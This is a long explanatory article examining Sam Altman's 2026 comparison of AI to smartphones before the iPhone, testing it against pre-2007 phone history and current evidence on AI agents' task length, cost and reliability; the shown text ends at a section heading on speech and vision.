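# Sam Altman's comparison of AI with smartphones before the iPhone

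## What Altman said and what the comparison claims

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an August 2026 interview that artificial intelligence resembles the smartphone before the iPhone. Phones that could send email and open web pages were on sale for years before Apple released the iPhone in 2007, but the iPhone set the pattern for how people use phones today. In Altman's view, the technology for AI is in place, but the product that would change how people use it has yet to appear. He calls that product's arrival AI's "iPhone moment".

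OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this kind of AI to a mass public from late 2022. Altman co-founded the company in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, according to the biography in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups. He has spent much of his career judging other people's products. He also sells the technology he calls complete, which matters when weighing that claim.

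### The interview

Altman made the comparison while speaking to David Senra, a podcaster who interviews company founders. The episode runs for more than an hour and came out on Sunday 23 August 2026. Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) first reported on it that day. Most of the conversation is about other subjects, such as how OpenAI began, what computing power costs and who should control AI.

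The comparison arose after Senra asked Altman whether he ever catches himself clinging to old ways of working. Altman admitted that he still goes through his email by hand, although he has Codex, an agent that OpenAI first sold as a tool for programmers. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software, websites or other tools. Senra then asked what it would take for Altman to adopt his own product more fully.

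虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), a long Chinese translation on the business site Huxiu, gives the clearest record of the order in which Altman answered. He first said he did not know. He then said that perhaps deep habits only ever change gradually, and that OpenAI also had to build better products so that the move would feel natural. TNW's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* quotes him in English as saying that people are now "straddling these two worlds". One world is the ordinary computer and the other is Codex, which can operate the computer for them, and he said people do not know when to use which. "I think this is mostly a product failure," he added.

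Altman then turned to the smartphone. The present phase "reminds me of like smartphones before the iPhone", he said, as quoted by The AI Corner, a newsletter whose writer watched the full interview. He had owned a Palm Treo, a phone with a small keyboard, in 2003 or 2004, when much of the technology already existed. The Treo had no multi-touch, which tracks several fingers at once and allows gestures such as pinching. More important to Altman, it lacked the product ideas that made the iPhone what it was. He concluded that AI has "all of the technological pieces" but has not had "the iPhone moment of completely changing how someone interfaces with technology".

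TNW's reordering changes the meaning of Altman's remarks. It printed the sentence about the iPhone moment before the "product failure", so "this" appears to refer to the whole absence of an iPhone moment. Altman was using "this" for a narrower problem, that companies have set a new way of working beside the old one and people cannot tell when to switch. He then brought up the phone of 2003 as an earlier case of the same problem. TNW also left out his remark about multi-touch, which matters because in it Altman conceded that the early smartphone lacked a piece of technology as well as an idea.

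### Words that are not Altman's

Some of what has circulated as Altman's comparison came from the people reporting it. In *AI awaiting its iPhone moment, says Altman*, published on the Apple news site 9to5Mac, Lovejoy (2026) wrote that many people in the technology world had owned Windows CE, Nokia and PalmOS devices since the mid-1990s. Lovejoy added this background himself, but a hasty reader could attribute it to Altman because it directly follows a summary of Altman's view. Altman named one device, the Treo, in his answer about the iPhone moment. Lovejoy was working from TNW's report and told his readers that the episode was still in his queue.

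It is harder to establish whether Altman said "Palm Pilot stage". *Sam Altman admits the AI boom hasn't had its 'iPhone moment' yet* (Nasir, 2026), a report for the technology site TweakTown, quotes the phrase in its opening sentence as Altman's description of where the adoption of AI now stands. It quotes only those three words, which TweakTown also used as a tag for the article. The phrase does not occur in the answer that contains the comparison. Altman may have used it elsewhere in the hour, but unless someone can point to the sentence, it is safer to treat it as TweakTown's label. The distinction matters because the PalmPilot was a pocket organiser of the late 1990s that could not make a call, whereas the Treo was already a smartphone. A "Palm Pilot stage" would put AI a good deal further back than Altman did, at a time when nobody had yet combined the main parts in one successful device.

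Two smaller differences between the reports affect the argument. The English reports mention a single missing "product idea", while the Chinese translation has the plural, "product ideas". The plural suggests that closing the gap would take longer than it would if one inspired product were enough. The Chinese text also has Altman saying that AI's pieces are "basically" in place. The English versions from Nasir and TNW, which differ only by a stray "like", are firmer because both have him saying "all".

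### Interface, device and model

Altman did not define his terms, so the comparison is easy to misread. An *interface* is all the hardware and software through which a person tells a machine what to do and sees what it has done, including the keyboard and the on-screen menus. *Technological pieces* are the component abilities a product needs, such as a touch screen for a phone or a capable model for an AI assistant. Altman never listed AI's pieces. The newsletter The AI Corner did (intelligent models, agents, and models that can take in ever more text at once), but its list is an interpretation of what he said.

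An *iPhone moment* is the arrival of a product that completely changes how people interact with a technology whose parts already exist. Altman did not specify how many people have to change, since he spoke only of how "someone" interfaces with technology. A Chinese digest of the interview, 凤凰网's *奥特曼最新采访：AI还没有到iPhone时刻，不缺技术缺交互* (2026), set a stricter standard, saying that the moment comes when everyone feels that there is no going back to the old way. A programmer who now hands most of the day's work to an agent might meet Altman's standard, but would be only a single early case under the digest's.

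Altman's sentence was only about the interface, which can change separately from the device and the model. ChatGPT gave the public a new interface, a text box in a web browser, on computers people already owned, and Codex also runs on ordinary machines. Most new phones have a faster chip but keep the same grid of icons. When OpenAI added GPT-4 to ChatGPT in 2023, customers got a better model but kept typing into the same box. The iPhone introduced a new device and a new interface together, so the phrase "iPhone moment" leads people to expect a gadget.

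When asked next about the limits of the latest models, Altman declined to call them smart enough, because he thinks OpenAI should always try to make them smarter. Later in the conversation, he said the most important thing for the company was to build sufficiently intelligent models and get them to large numbers of people, and that he trusted the rest to follow. This is in tension with "mostly a product failure", because if the rest follows from good models, the missing product will come in time without OpenAI searching very hard for it.

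### Earlier remarks

In May 2024, on the *All-In* podcast, Altman called the iPhone "the greatest piece of technology humanity has ever made", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on iPhones, Music, Training Data*. He said he did not know what would come after it and that the bar was "quite high", but he thought talking to a machine felt like a different way to use a computer. According to a summary of the interview on TubeGraph, he was looking for a "really different interaction paradigm". He was therefore already suggesting, two years before he spoke to Senra, that the next step would be a new interface, but he did not claim that the parts were ready.

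Altman came closer to that claim in June 2025, when Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator as Altman once did, interviewed him before an audience of young founders. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman described a "product overhang", in which the products people had built were "way down here" compared with what the models could do. He said that even if the models stopped improving, people would still have a huge amount to build. He was talking chiefly about reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and he found the lag unsurprising because they were "pretty new". Fourteen months later, he described a similar gap as a failure.

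In the same conversation he counted only two big revolutions in computer interfaces in about fifty years: the keyboard, mouse and screen, and then touch and phones. He thought AI made another possible. He imagined an interface that "almost melts away", in which a person says in the morning what should happen that day and trusts the computer to do it and interrupt only when necessary. Using his own phone, by contrast, felt to him like being bumped into while walking through Times Square. He also promised new devices. But when Tan raised *Her*, the 2013 film about a man and his AI companion, Altman said the key was the companion's ability to run in the background, not the little piece of hardware.

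By May 2026 he was giving hardware more weight. Business Today's *Sam Altman calls iPhone ‘greatest hardware ever’* (2026) reported that in a video on X he called the iPhone "the greatest piece of consumer hardware ever made" and added that Apple had not designed it with AI in mind. He complained that current devices work only while someone is actively using them, and said a future assistant might have to follow conversations as they happen and remember earlier ones. This is compatible with what he told Senra three months later, since a product idea may well require a new device. But in May the obstacle he described was the existing phone, while in August it was the lack of a good reason to stop working in the old way, which he illustrated with software on an ordinary computer.

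### The argument in steps

Altman offered a comparison in conversation, and nobody should expect a proof from it. Written out as an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Before 2007, most of the technology that the iPhone needed already existed.
2. Smartphones had nevertheless not changed most people's lives, because the product idea was missing.
3. AI now has its technological pieces.
4. People use AI less than its abilities allow, or use it in older ways.
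5. Therefore what AI lacks is a product.

Altman stated the first premise himself, basing it on one phone he had owned and making an exception for multi-touch. He stated only half of the second premise when he said that the missing product ideas mattered more than the missing touch screen. He did not say that the lack of those ideas kept most people from using smartphones, and slow networks or high prices might have had the same effect. The comparison needs that causal claim, because without it the history gives no reason to think that the lack of a product is holding AI back.

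Altman stated the third premise himself, and he put it more strongly than the first. The phone of 2003 had most of its pieces, while AI in 2026 supposedly has all of them. The history would support him better if AI, too, still lacked something like multi-touch. He may think it does, since moments later he complained that AI knew too little about him to be as useful as he would like. If that knowledge counts as a piece, premise 3 is false by his own account. Altman also has an interest in people believing that the models are ready, because his company sells them. His verdict on the products is easier to take at face value, because it counts against his company.

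Altman gave two pieces of evidence for the fourth premise: his own inbox and his impression that people do not know when to use which tool. The overhang of 2025 was a gap between what models could do and what developers had built with them, so it is not a third piece of evidence. That kind of gap closes when someone builds the product. Codex is such a product, and Altman, whose company makes it, has it on his computer but still sorts his email by hand. Codex may be a poor product for that purpose, or it may equally be a good one that he does not use because of twenty years of habit.

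The conclusion rests on an analogy between AI and smartphones before the iPhone. In both cases the parts were ready but use lagged, so the cause is assumed to be the same. This inference holds only if nothing else explains the lag as well as a missing product does, and Altman offered another explanation in the same interview, the inertia of people and of the economy. His "mostly" is compatible with both explanations. The precedent is also a single case, remembered because it succeeded. A technology can have all its parts ready and never get a product that brings it into wide use. In his answer to Senra, Altman gave no date for AI's iPhone moment and did not say that OpenAI would bring it about.

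## What smartphones lacked before the iPhone

Altman's first two premises are that the iPhone's technology mostly existed before 2007 and that smartphones lacked only the product idea. His memory of one Palm Treo is not enough to support them. Testing them requires looking at other phones of the time and at when each of the iPhone's parts became good enough for a phone.

### Smartphones in 2006

Smartphones were already a sizeable business when Apple announced the iPhone in January 2007. The market researcher Canalys estimated that makers shipped 64.1 million smartphones in 2006, 63% more than in 2005 (*64 million smart phones shipped worldwide in 2006*, 2007). ABI Research put the 2006 figure at 70.9 million (FierceWireless, *Nokia leads in smartphones*). Most people still bought simpler phones. Strategy Analytics estimated that makers shipped 1.13 billion phones of all kinds in 2007 (The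 Register, 2008). Canalys counted 118 million smartphones that year, about one phone in ten (All About Symbian, *The State of the Smartphone Market*).

Five operating systems had nearly the whole market. The shares below are Canalys' figures for 2006 and include some handheld computers that could not make calls.

| System | Share | Typical phone | How people operated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian | 67% | Nokia N73 | Number pad, joystick and two keys whose functions changed with the screen |
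| Windows Mobile | 14% | Motorola Q | Keys on some models, a stylus and a small Start menu on others |
| BlackBerry | 7% | BlackBerry Pearl | Small keyboard, with a wheel or trackball for moving through lists |
| Linux | 6% | Motorola phones sold in China | Varied by maker, often with a stylus |
| Palm OS | 5% | Palm Treo | Keyboard, five-way control and stylus |

The Treo 600, on sale from late 2003, is a good example of what using such a phone involved. Its manual, Handspring's *using your Treo* (2003), has a reading schedule for new owners: the basics on the first day, the web and messaging in the first week, and adding programs in the first month. Three of the buttons on the front each opened a second program if the owner pressed the Option key first. Menus stayed hidden until the owner pressed a Menu key. The owner selected items on the screen by tapping them with the stylus or by moving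 a highlight onto them with the five-way control.

The Treo 600's screen was 160 pixels square, so the browser rearranged each web page into one narrow column. In *Treo 600*, a review for a Treo owners' site, Ducker (2004) liked the browser and used it often, but he put his download speed at 10 to 15 kilobits a second. Taken literally, that means a 100-kilobyte page took about a minute to download. Some sites were too large to display and stopped loading with an error.

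The other systems had different strengths. BlackBerrys delivered email as it arrived. Nokia's newer phones could show a whole web page, though the owner had to move a pointer around it with the joystick. Microsoft's system, built on Windows CE and earlier sold as Pocket PC, was on more than 140 devices from 125 mobile operators by March 2007, according to Directions on Microsoft (2007).

When Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, introduced the iPhone, he showed a Motorola Q, a BlackBerry, a Treo and a Nokia E62. According to All About Steve Jobs' transcript, *Macworld 2007* (2007), he complained that the keys and buttons on the lower part of each phone were the same for every program, and that the maker could not change them after selling the phone. All four phones had full keyboards, which suited his argument, but much of Nokia's sales volume came from phones like the N73, which had an ordinary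 number pad.

Altman also views the period from an American perspective. Palm shipped almost three-quarters of its devices in North America. Nokia, which had half the world market, was weakest there, but in Europe and Asia a smartphone was usually a Nokia.

### When each part was ready

How much of the technology was ready in 2003, around the time Altman had his Treo, differs from part to part.

| Part | In 2003 | In 2007 |
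|---|---|---|
| Multi-touch | Research screens, and opaque pads for desktop computers | On the iPhone's glass screen |
| Capacitive screen, which senses a finger without pressure | Decades old, but not on the Treo | On the LG Prada (March) and the iPhone (June) |
| Processor | 144 MHz in the Treo 600 | 412 MHz in the iPhone |
| Working memory | 32 MB, shared with the owner's files | 128 MB |
| Storage | 24 MB free, plus memory cards | 4 or 8 GB of flash memory |
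| Mobile data | Slow networks of the GPRS generation | Faster EDGE and Wi-Fi on the iPhone, 3G on many rivals |
| Browser | Pages in one column | Safari, showing whole pages |

Multi-touch, the one piece Altman granted was missing, was about twenty years old by then. Bill Buxton, who worked on it at the University of Toronto, traces its development in *Multi-Touch Systems that I Have Known and Loved* (Buxton, 2007). In 1982 a Toronto student, Nimish Mehta, built a frosted-glass panel with a camera behind it that could see several fingers pressing at once. Myron Krueger was using the pinch gesture in 1983, with cameras that tracked people's hands. In 1984 Bob Boie at Bell Labs laid transparent sensors over a computer screen so people could move the pictures on it with their fingers. Buxton's group thought Boie's screen was so far ahead of its own that it stopped building hardware and waited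 to use his, but it never got to.

FingerWorks, a small company founded in 1998 by two researchers from the University of Delaware, brought multi-touch to market. Its touchpad for desktop computers cost $179 in 2003, according to Buxton's notes, *iGesture Pad*. No phone on sale that year had a multi-touch screen. The Lemur, a controller for musicians and one of the first products with a transparent multi-touch surface, had its first public showing in August 2004. Apple bought FingerWorks in early 2005 and hired its founders.

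The operating system and the hardware to run it were further from ready. Apple wanted to reuse its Mac software, and in *Inside Apple Software Design* (Chen and Kocienda, 2019), Ken Kocienda, an engineer on the project, describes how the team fit the core of the Mac's operating system, including its networking and graphics, onto a phone. His first job was to shrink Safari, the Mac's web browser. Safari dates from 2003, so it existed when Altman had his Treo. But no product idea would have made the Mac's software run well on that phone, which had a quarter of the iPhone's working memory and a 160-pixel screen.

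The case for a missing idea is stronger by late 2006. Palm's Treo 680, released that November, had a processor more than twice as fast as the Treo 600's and a screen with four times as many pixels. Yet Palm had done little with the better hardware for web browsing. The phone's user guide still credits NetFront 3.0, the same browser version listed in the 2003 manual (Palm, 2006).

One necessary piece, a usable on-screen keyboard, was not for sale anywhere. Jobs had ruled out a physical keyboard because he wanted the whole front of the phone free for whatever program was open. In the autumn of 2005, the on-screen keyboard still did not work. Its keys were smaller than a fingertip, and people could not feel or see which one they were hitting. A manager told all of the roughly twenty engineers to drop their other work and fix the keyboard. After many trial versions, they solved the problem with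 software that used a dictionary to change what people had typed into what they had probably meant. Here the product idea came first and Apple then had to develop the missing technology, whereas in Altman's account the pieces existed before the idea.

The idea was not entirely new, either. Buxton points to a 1983 paper from Bell Labs on "soft machines", devices that draw their buttons on a touch screen so that the controls can change with the task. Jobs made a very similar case on stage 24 years later. IBM's Simon, which Buxton dates to 1992 and calls arguably the first smartphone, worked this way, with a screen that sensed one touch at a time. The Neonode N1, a Swedish phone that shipped in 2004, relied heavily on finger swipes. Several companies had the right general idea before Apple, but their parts were not yet good enough to carry it out well.

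### Finding a restaurant and calling it

Finding a nearby restaurant and calling it shows how much the interface changed. The Treo steps below follow Handspring's manual and assume that the owner knows a directory website. The iPhone steps follow Jobs's demonstration, in which he found a Starbucks near the conference hall and called it. Each action with its own purpose counts as one step, however many key presses it takes.

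| Step | Treo 600 (2003) | iPhone (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press Option and the Phone button to open the browser | Tap Maps |
| 2 | Choose the icon for entering a web address | Bring up the neighbourhood on the map |
| 3 | Type the directory's address | Type a name and search |
| 4 | Move to the search box and type what to look for | Tap a restaurant in the results |
| 5 | Move to the search button and press it | Tap its phone number |
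| 6 | Scroll down the results to a phone number | |
| 7 | Move the highlight onto the number | |
| 8 | Press the centre button to dial | |

The Treo took eight steps and the iPhone five, a smaller gap than the iPhone's reputation suggests. A shortcut key for the directory site, which the Treo allowed, would cut its count to seven. The Treo could also recognise a phone number on a web page and dial it. But the count leaves out a lot of effort. Moving the highlight through a page took one press for every link on the way, and the owner had to wait for at least two pages to load over a slow connection.

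Many of the steps the iPhone saved were due to Google Maps, which did not exist until 2005. TreoCentral's writer pointed out during live coverage of Apple's launch event that Treo owners had Google Maps too, with the same satellite pictures. With that program, a Treo would have needed about as many steps as the iPhone. The steps still felt different, because iPhone users touched the thing they wanted and could enlarge the map by spreading two fingers or tapping twice. However, the first iPhone had no GPS, so Jobs had to tell the map where he was.

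### Why the iPhone sold

The iPhone took years to reach a mass public. The figures below are Apple's own, for financial years that end in September.

| Year | iPhones sold | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1.4 million | US launch in June at $499 or $599; the dearer model fell to $399 in September |
| 2008 | 11.6 million | European launch in November; 3G model, $199 price and App Store in July |
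| 2009 | 20.7 million | Many more countries; an older model at $99 from June |
| 2010 | 40.0 million | iPhone 4 in June |
| 2011 | 72.3 million | End of AT&T's exclusive hold on US sales in February |
| 2012 | 125.0 million | iPhone 4S, with an older model free on contract |

Apple sold 6.1 million of the first iPhone in just over a year. Its successor, the iPhone 3G, helped Apple sell 6.9 million phones in one quarter, from July to September 2008. In 2013, six years after the first iPhone's launch, the Pew Research Center found for the first time that a majority of American adults owned a smartphone, and many of those phones ran Google's Android.

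The iPhone's first-year sales are the best evidence that the interface mattered. In its first full quarter, the iPhone outsold every smartphone in North America except the BlackBerry, as Elmer-DeWitt (2007) reported in *iPhone’s Q3 sales second only to Blackberry in U.S*. For the last quarter of 2007, Canalys put Apple's share of the US market at 28%, compared with 41% for BlackBerry, 21% for all Windows Mobile phones combined and 9% for Palm, according to PalmInfocenter's *Smartphones Showed Strong Growth in 2007*.

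Apple managed this with a phone that lacked many of its rivals' features. Of the Symbian models of 2007, 68% had 3G and 29% had GPS, and their owners could choose from 8,736 third-party programs, according to Digital-Lifestyles' *Symbian Shift 77.3m Units In 2007*. The iPhone had no 3G, no GPS and no store where owners could get third-party programs. It was also expensive, while competition had already pushed some rival smartphones below $200 in 2006, according to IDC, cited in PalmInfocenter's *Converged Mobile Device Market Grows 42% in 2006*. People paid more for fewer features, and the obvious reason is that they found the phone and its browser much better to use.

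Apple's name may account for some of those sales. Jobs expected to ship the hundred-millionth iPod in 2007, so tens of millions of people already knew how to load music onto an Apple device, and the process was the same on the iPhone. Results were weaker outside the United States. Apple came fifth in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the last quarter of 2007, although the iPhone was on sale there for only part of the quarter and in only three countries. Symbian's worldwide share for the year was 67%, the same as before the iPhone.

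Better components explain the timing of the iPhone more than its success over other phones. Its rivals could buy the same parts, and Samsung, which made its own smartphones, manufactured the iPhone's processor. Multi-touch was harder to match because Apple had bought the specialists, but the first iPhone used it sparingly, mainly for zooming. Until about a year after launch, owners could not hold the shift key with one finger while typing a letter with another. This case fits well with Buxton's general view that a new technology is seldom enough to make a product succeed.

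From 2008, the arrangements around the phone, such as operator terms, pricing and app distribution, mattered most. Before the iPhone, mobile operators usually decided what a phone could do on their networks. Cingular, soon to become part of AT&T, left the design to Apple and changed its own systems so that owners could pick voicemails from a list. AT&T also sold the phone with unlimited data, so people could browse without tracking their usage. In July 2008, 3G, the $199 price and the App Store all arrived on the same day, and the phone went on sale in more countries. The sales figures don't show how much each change contributed. AT&T also charged ten dollars a month more for data on the new model, which over a two-year contract cost buyers more than the price cut saved them.

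Rivals were also growing quickly by then. Elmer-DeWitt (2009), in *iPhone sales grew 245% in 2008*, reports figures from the research firm Gartner. The 245% figure overstates Apple's growth because the iPhone was on sale for only half of 2007. Between the fourth quarters of 2007 and 2008, sales grew 111% for the iPhone, 85% for BlackBerry and 138% for Samsung, which had a new touch-screen phone.

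Altman saw the importance of outside programs firsthand. His first company, Loopt, made a program that showed people where their friends were. On the podcast The Social Radars, he recalled that he had an "old Palm Treo" in 2005 when he took the call offering to fund Loopt. Before the App Store, Loopt could reach people only through deals with mobile operators. Altman said the experience taught him never again to depend on a few companies with total control over his business.

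In June 2008, Altman got a place in Apple's presentation of the App Store. His team spent two weeks on Apple's campus building the program and revising it to suit Apple's designers. Then he auditioned in front of Jobs in a dark theatre and froze. On the day of the presentation, he wasn't nervous. He showed a map with his friends' pictures on it and explained that people could see what their friends were doing, then message or call them from the same screen, as described in Luxurylaunches' *16 years ago, OpenAI founder Sam Altman nervously shared the stage with*. Apple did not have to think of this use for its phone or build it.

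Loopt never found a mass audience and later sold for $43 million. The App Store freed developers from bargaining with operators, but Apple now decided which apps to allow, and people still had to want them. Even so, the store let thousands of companies try out product ideas on a phone that Apple had already sold. Altman leaves this out of his comparison. He spoke of the ideas that made the iPhone what it was, but the phone was still acquiring its best-known uses a year after launch.

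The history therefore supports his first premise for 2007 but not for 2003. The Treo he remembers had too little memory, an inadequate screen, a slow network connection and no multi-touch, so even a brilliant designer could not have turned it into an iPhone. By 2006 most of the parts were available, and Palm's neglect of its browser shows that established companies were wasting them. The second premise is about half right. A much better product won over buyers who had ignored smartphones, even at a higher price. But the general idea dated from the 1980s, and growing from a few million buyers to hundreds of millions also required cheaper phones, faster networks, more mobile operators and software from outside developers.

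### What the doubters got wrong

Many informed people expected the iPhone to struggle, and most of their objections were accurate. TreoCentral's writer thought the phone was beautiful but wondered how good the touch keyboard would be, and expected the lack of corporate email to put off businesses. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, mocked it as the most expensive phone in the world, with no keyboard. ABI Research refused to call it a smartphone because owners could not add programs. In January 2008, Strategy Analytics still listed the price as a barrier to growth.

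The doubters' mistake was to treat the phone of 2007 as finished. Within thirteen months of the launch, Apple had cut the entry price from $499 to $199, added corporate email and opened the App Store. It could deliver much of this through software updates, even to owners of the first model. Jobs had claimed this advantage for a phone without fixed buttons. The one objection Apple never gave way on was the lack of a physical keyboard, and the doubters based that objection on touch screens without Kocienda's autocorrection software.

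Market forecasters made a different error by looking for change only among existing competitors. A month after Jobs's presentation, Canalys predicted growth for Linux phones, Windows Mobile and mobile email in a release that did not mention Apple. ABI forecast that Symbian's share would fall from 73% to 46% as Windows Mobile and Linux gained. Symbian did eventually collapse, and Linux replaced it in the form of Google's Android, which first went on sale in October 2008.

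## Whether AI has all the technological pieces

Altman did not list AI's technological pieces, so testing his third premise requires deciding what to count. He has in mind a general assistant that could take over work such as sorting email, which he still does by hand. A piece can exist for decades before it is good enough to sell, as multi-touch did, so the fair test is whether a capable company could build the assistant from the parts available in late 2026.

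Suppose someone asks an assistant to arrange a dinner for six friends next week. The errand needs at least these pieces:

| Piece | What the dinner requires |
|---|---|
| Ability on long tasks | Keeping going through several days of messages, replies and bookings |
| Reliability | Getting the date, the address and the number of guests right every time |
| Live speech and vision | Following a spoken change of plan, or reading a photographed menu |
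| Memory and context | Knowing who the friends are, what they eat and which evenings are free |
| Safe access to accounts | Using email, a calendar and a payment card without a stranger taking control |
| Speed and cost | Finishing sooner and more cheaply than the person would |

### Long tasks and falling costs

Altman's best evidence is the length of the tasks that AI can now complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives skilled people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. It works out how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. The model may finish much faster than the person did.

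Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and has lately been doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI describes similar progress among its own staff. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

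The exact number of hours deserves little weight. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR, where Cotra works, estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Very long tasks are scarce, and in January 2026 METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

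Equal multiples in task length can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This correction makes the recent growth more impressive, since it has come in the harder range.

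Costs have fallen even faster than horizons have grown. The research group Epoch AI found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. By comparison, the processor speed of a good phone roughly tripled in the four years between Altman's Treo and the iPhone.

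The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. Nils Lehr, an economist commenting on the article, asked how much of the fall is due to investors covering AI companies' losses. Some uses of AI are also still expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working for some researchers at OpenAI run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs. But cost is no longer a plausible obstacle to having AI book a dinner.

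Speed isn't a missing piece either, at least for work that runs in the background. The AI Corner quotes Altman telling Senra that Codex would get through his daily chores faster than he does. So he has a good case, or nearly one, on two of the six pieces, if long tasks are judged by what a model can do on a good attempt.

### What a 50% success rate means for an errand

People rarely hand over errands to an assistant that succeeds half the time. It would get about five of ten dinner bookings wrong, and they would have to check all ten to find out which. Such an assistant can still be useful to a programmer, because tests expose many of the failures and a failed attempt does little harm. But a wrong booking may go unnoticed until the guests arrive and find the restaurant closed.

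METR also calculates horizons at 80% success, and they are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025). Early in 2026, the best horizon was about twelve hours at 50% and about an hour and ten minutes at 80%. The 80% horizons were therefore between five and ten times shorter. If the same ratios apply to the newest models, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about two and a half to five hours at 80%. That is a rough extrapolation, and the ratios may differ on METR's new tasks.

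Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for sending email on another person's behalf. The horizon at 99% is hard to estimate because measuring it requires a great many tasks of similar length. With 31 long tasks, a single failure lowers the score to 97%.

AI agents do worse in real workplaces than on benchmarks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen's account of figures the company published in November. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. With a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, the agents' 50% horizon at OpenAI is a few hours at most, far below 27 hours.

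*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the same comparison at 80% success. It puts the benchmark-based horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure from inside Google. By those ratios, OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes.

Those ratios exaggerate the gap. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from scores on a different index rather than taking it from METR, and it is several times what METR's own ratios suggest. When he compared similar models, the gap shrank to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. He also discusses the objection that some tasks staff give agents may be impossible, which would lower the success rate unfairly. But the 12 minutes come from OpenAI's records of its own work, and even a generous allowance for impossible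 tasks would leave that figure well short of two and a half hours.

One reason for the difference is that benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but difficult where answers can't be judged quickly. METR has begun testing models on work that is harder to judge, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

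*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own employees' work. None met the standard Epoch expects of staff. An assistant that falls short of a good employee can still be useful, but its owner will have to check its work.

### Errors over fifty steps

Small error rates matter because an errand has many steps. Arranging the dinner might take fifty, such as opening a calendar, reading a reply, choosing a date, and filling in each box of a booking form. If every step must go right, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the chance of success is the success rate per step raised to the 50th power. At 99% a step, that is about 60%. At 99.9%, it is about 95%. To succeed on 99 errands in 100, the assistant could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

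Checking for errors changes these figures a lot. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, a check catches some of the errors, and the assistant retries those steps once with the same odds.

| Method | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% per step, no checking | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99% per step, check catches half of errors | 95% | 78% | 36% |
| 99% per step, check catches 90% of errors | 99% | 95% | 80% |
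| 99.9% per step, no checking | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A check that catches 90% of a model's errors is almost as useful as a model that makes 90% fewer errors. The first iPhone's keyboard used the same principle, with software that corrected typing errors instead of preventing them.

Retrying the whole task can help even more. A model that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 97% of the time, and falling prices make five attempts affordable. This works only if something can reliably pick out the good attempt and the bad ones do no harm. Programming often meets both conditions, since programmers can run tests and throw away code that fails. Parekh (2026) argues in *AI: Coding has a Compiler. Coworking has None* that most other office work has no equivalent check. Arranging the dinner falls in between, because software can confirm that a booking exists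 for six people on Thursday, but not that the place suits a friend who hates noise. Retrying also can't undo an invitation sent to the wrong person.

Retries also fail when a model makes the same mistake each time. The evidence on this is fairly encouraging. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly.

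A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries would succeed on all four 89% of the time, which is close to that result. The best models' errors therefore look scattered, and a second attempt can fix errors of that kind. Each of the five succeeded at least once in every family. The weaker models were far less consistent, and the largest gap between their rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

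An assistant that could predict its own failures would need less checking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this predictability and treats it as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency from one run to the next, robustness when conditions change, and the severity of failures. An assistant that handled 80 dinners in 100 would be a fine product if it handed back the other 20, but not if it botched them without warning. The paper finds that more capable agents are not automatically more reliable, so developers have to measure and improve reliability separately.

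### Speech and vision

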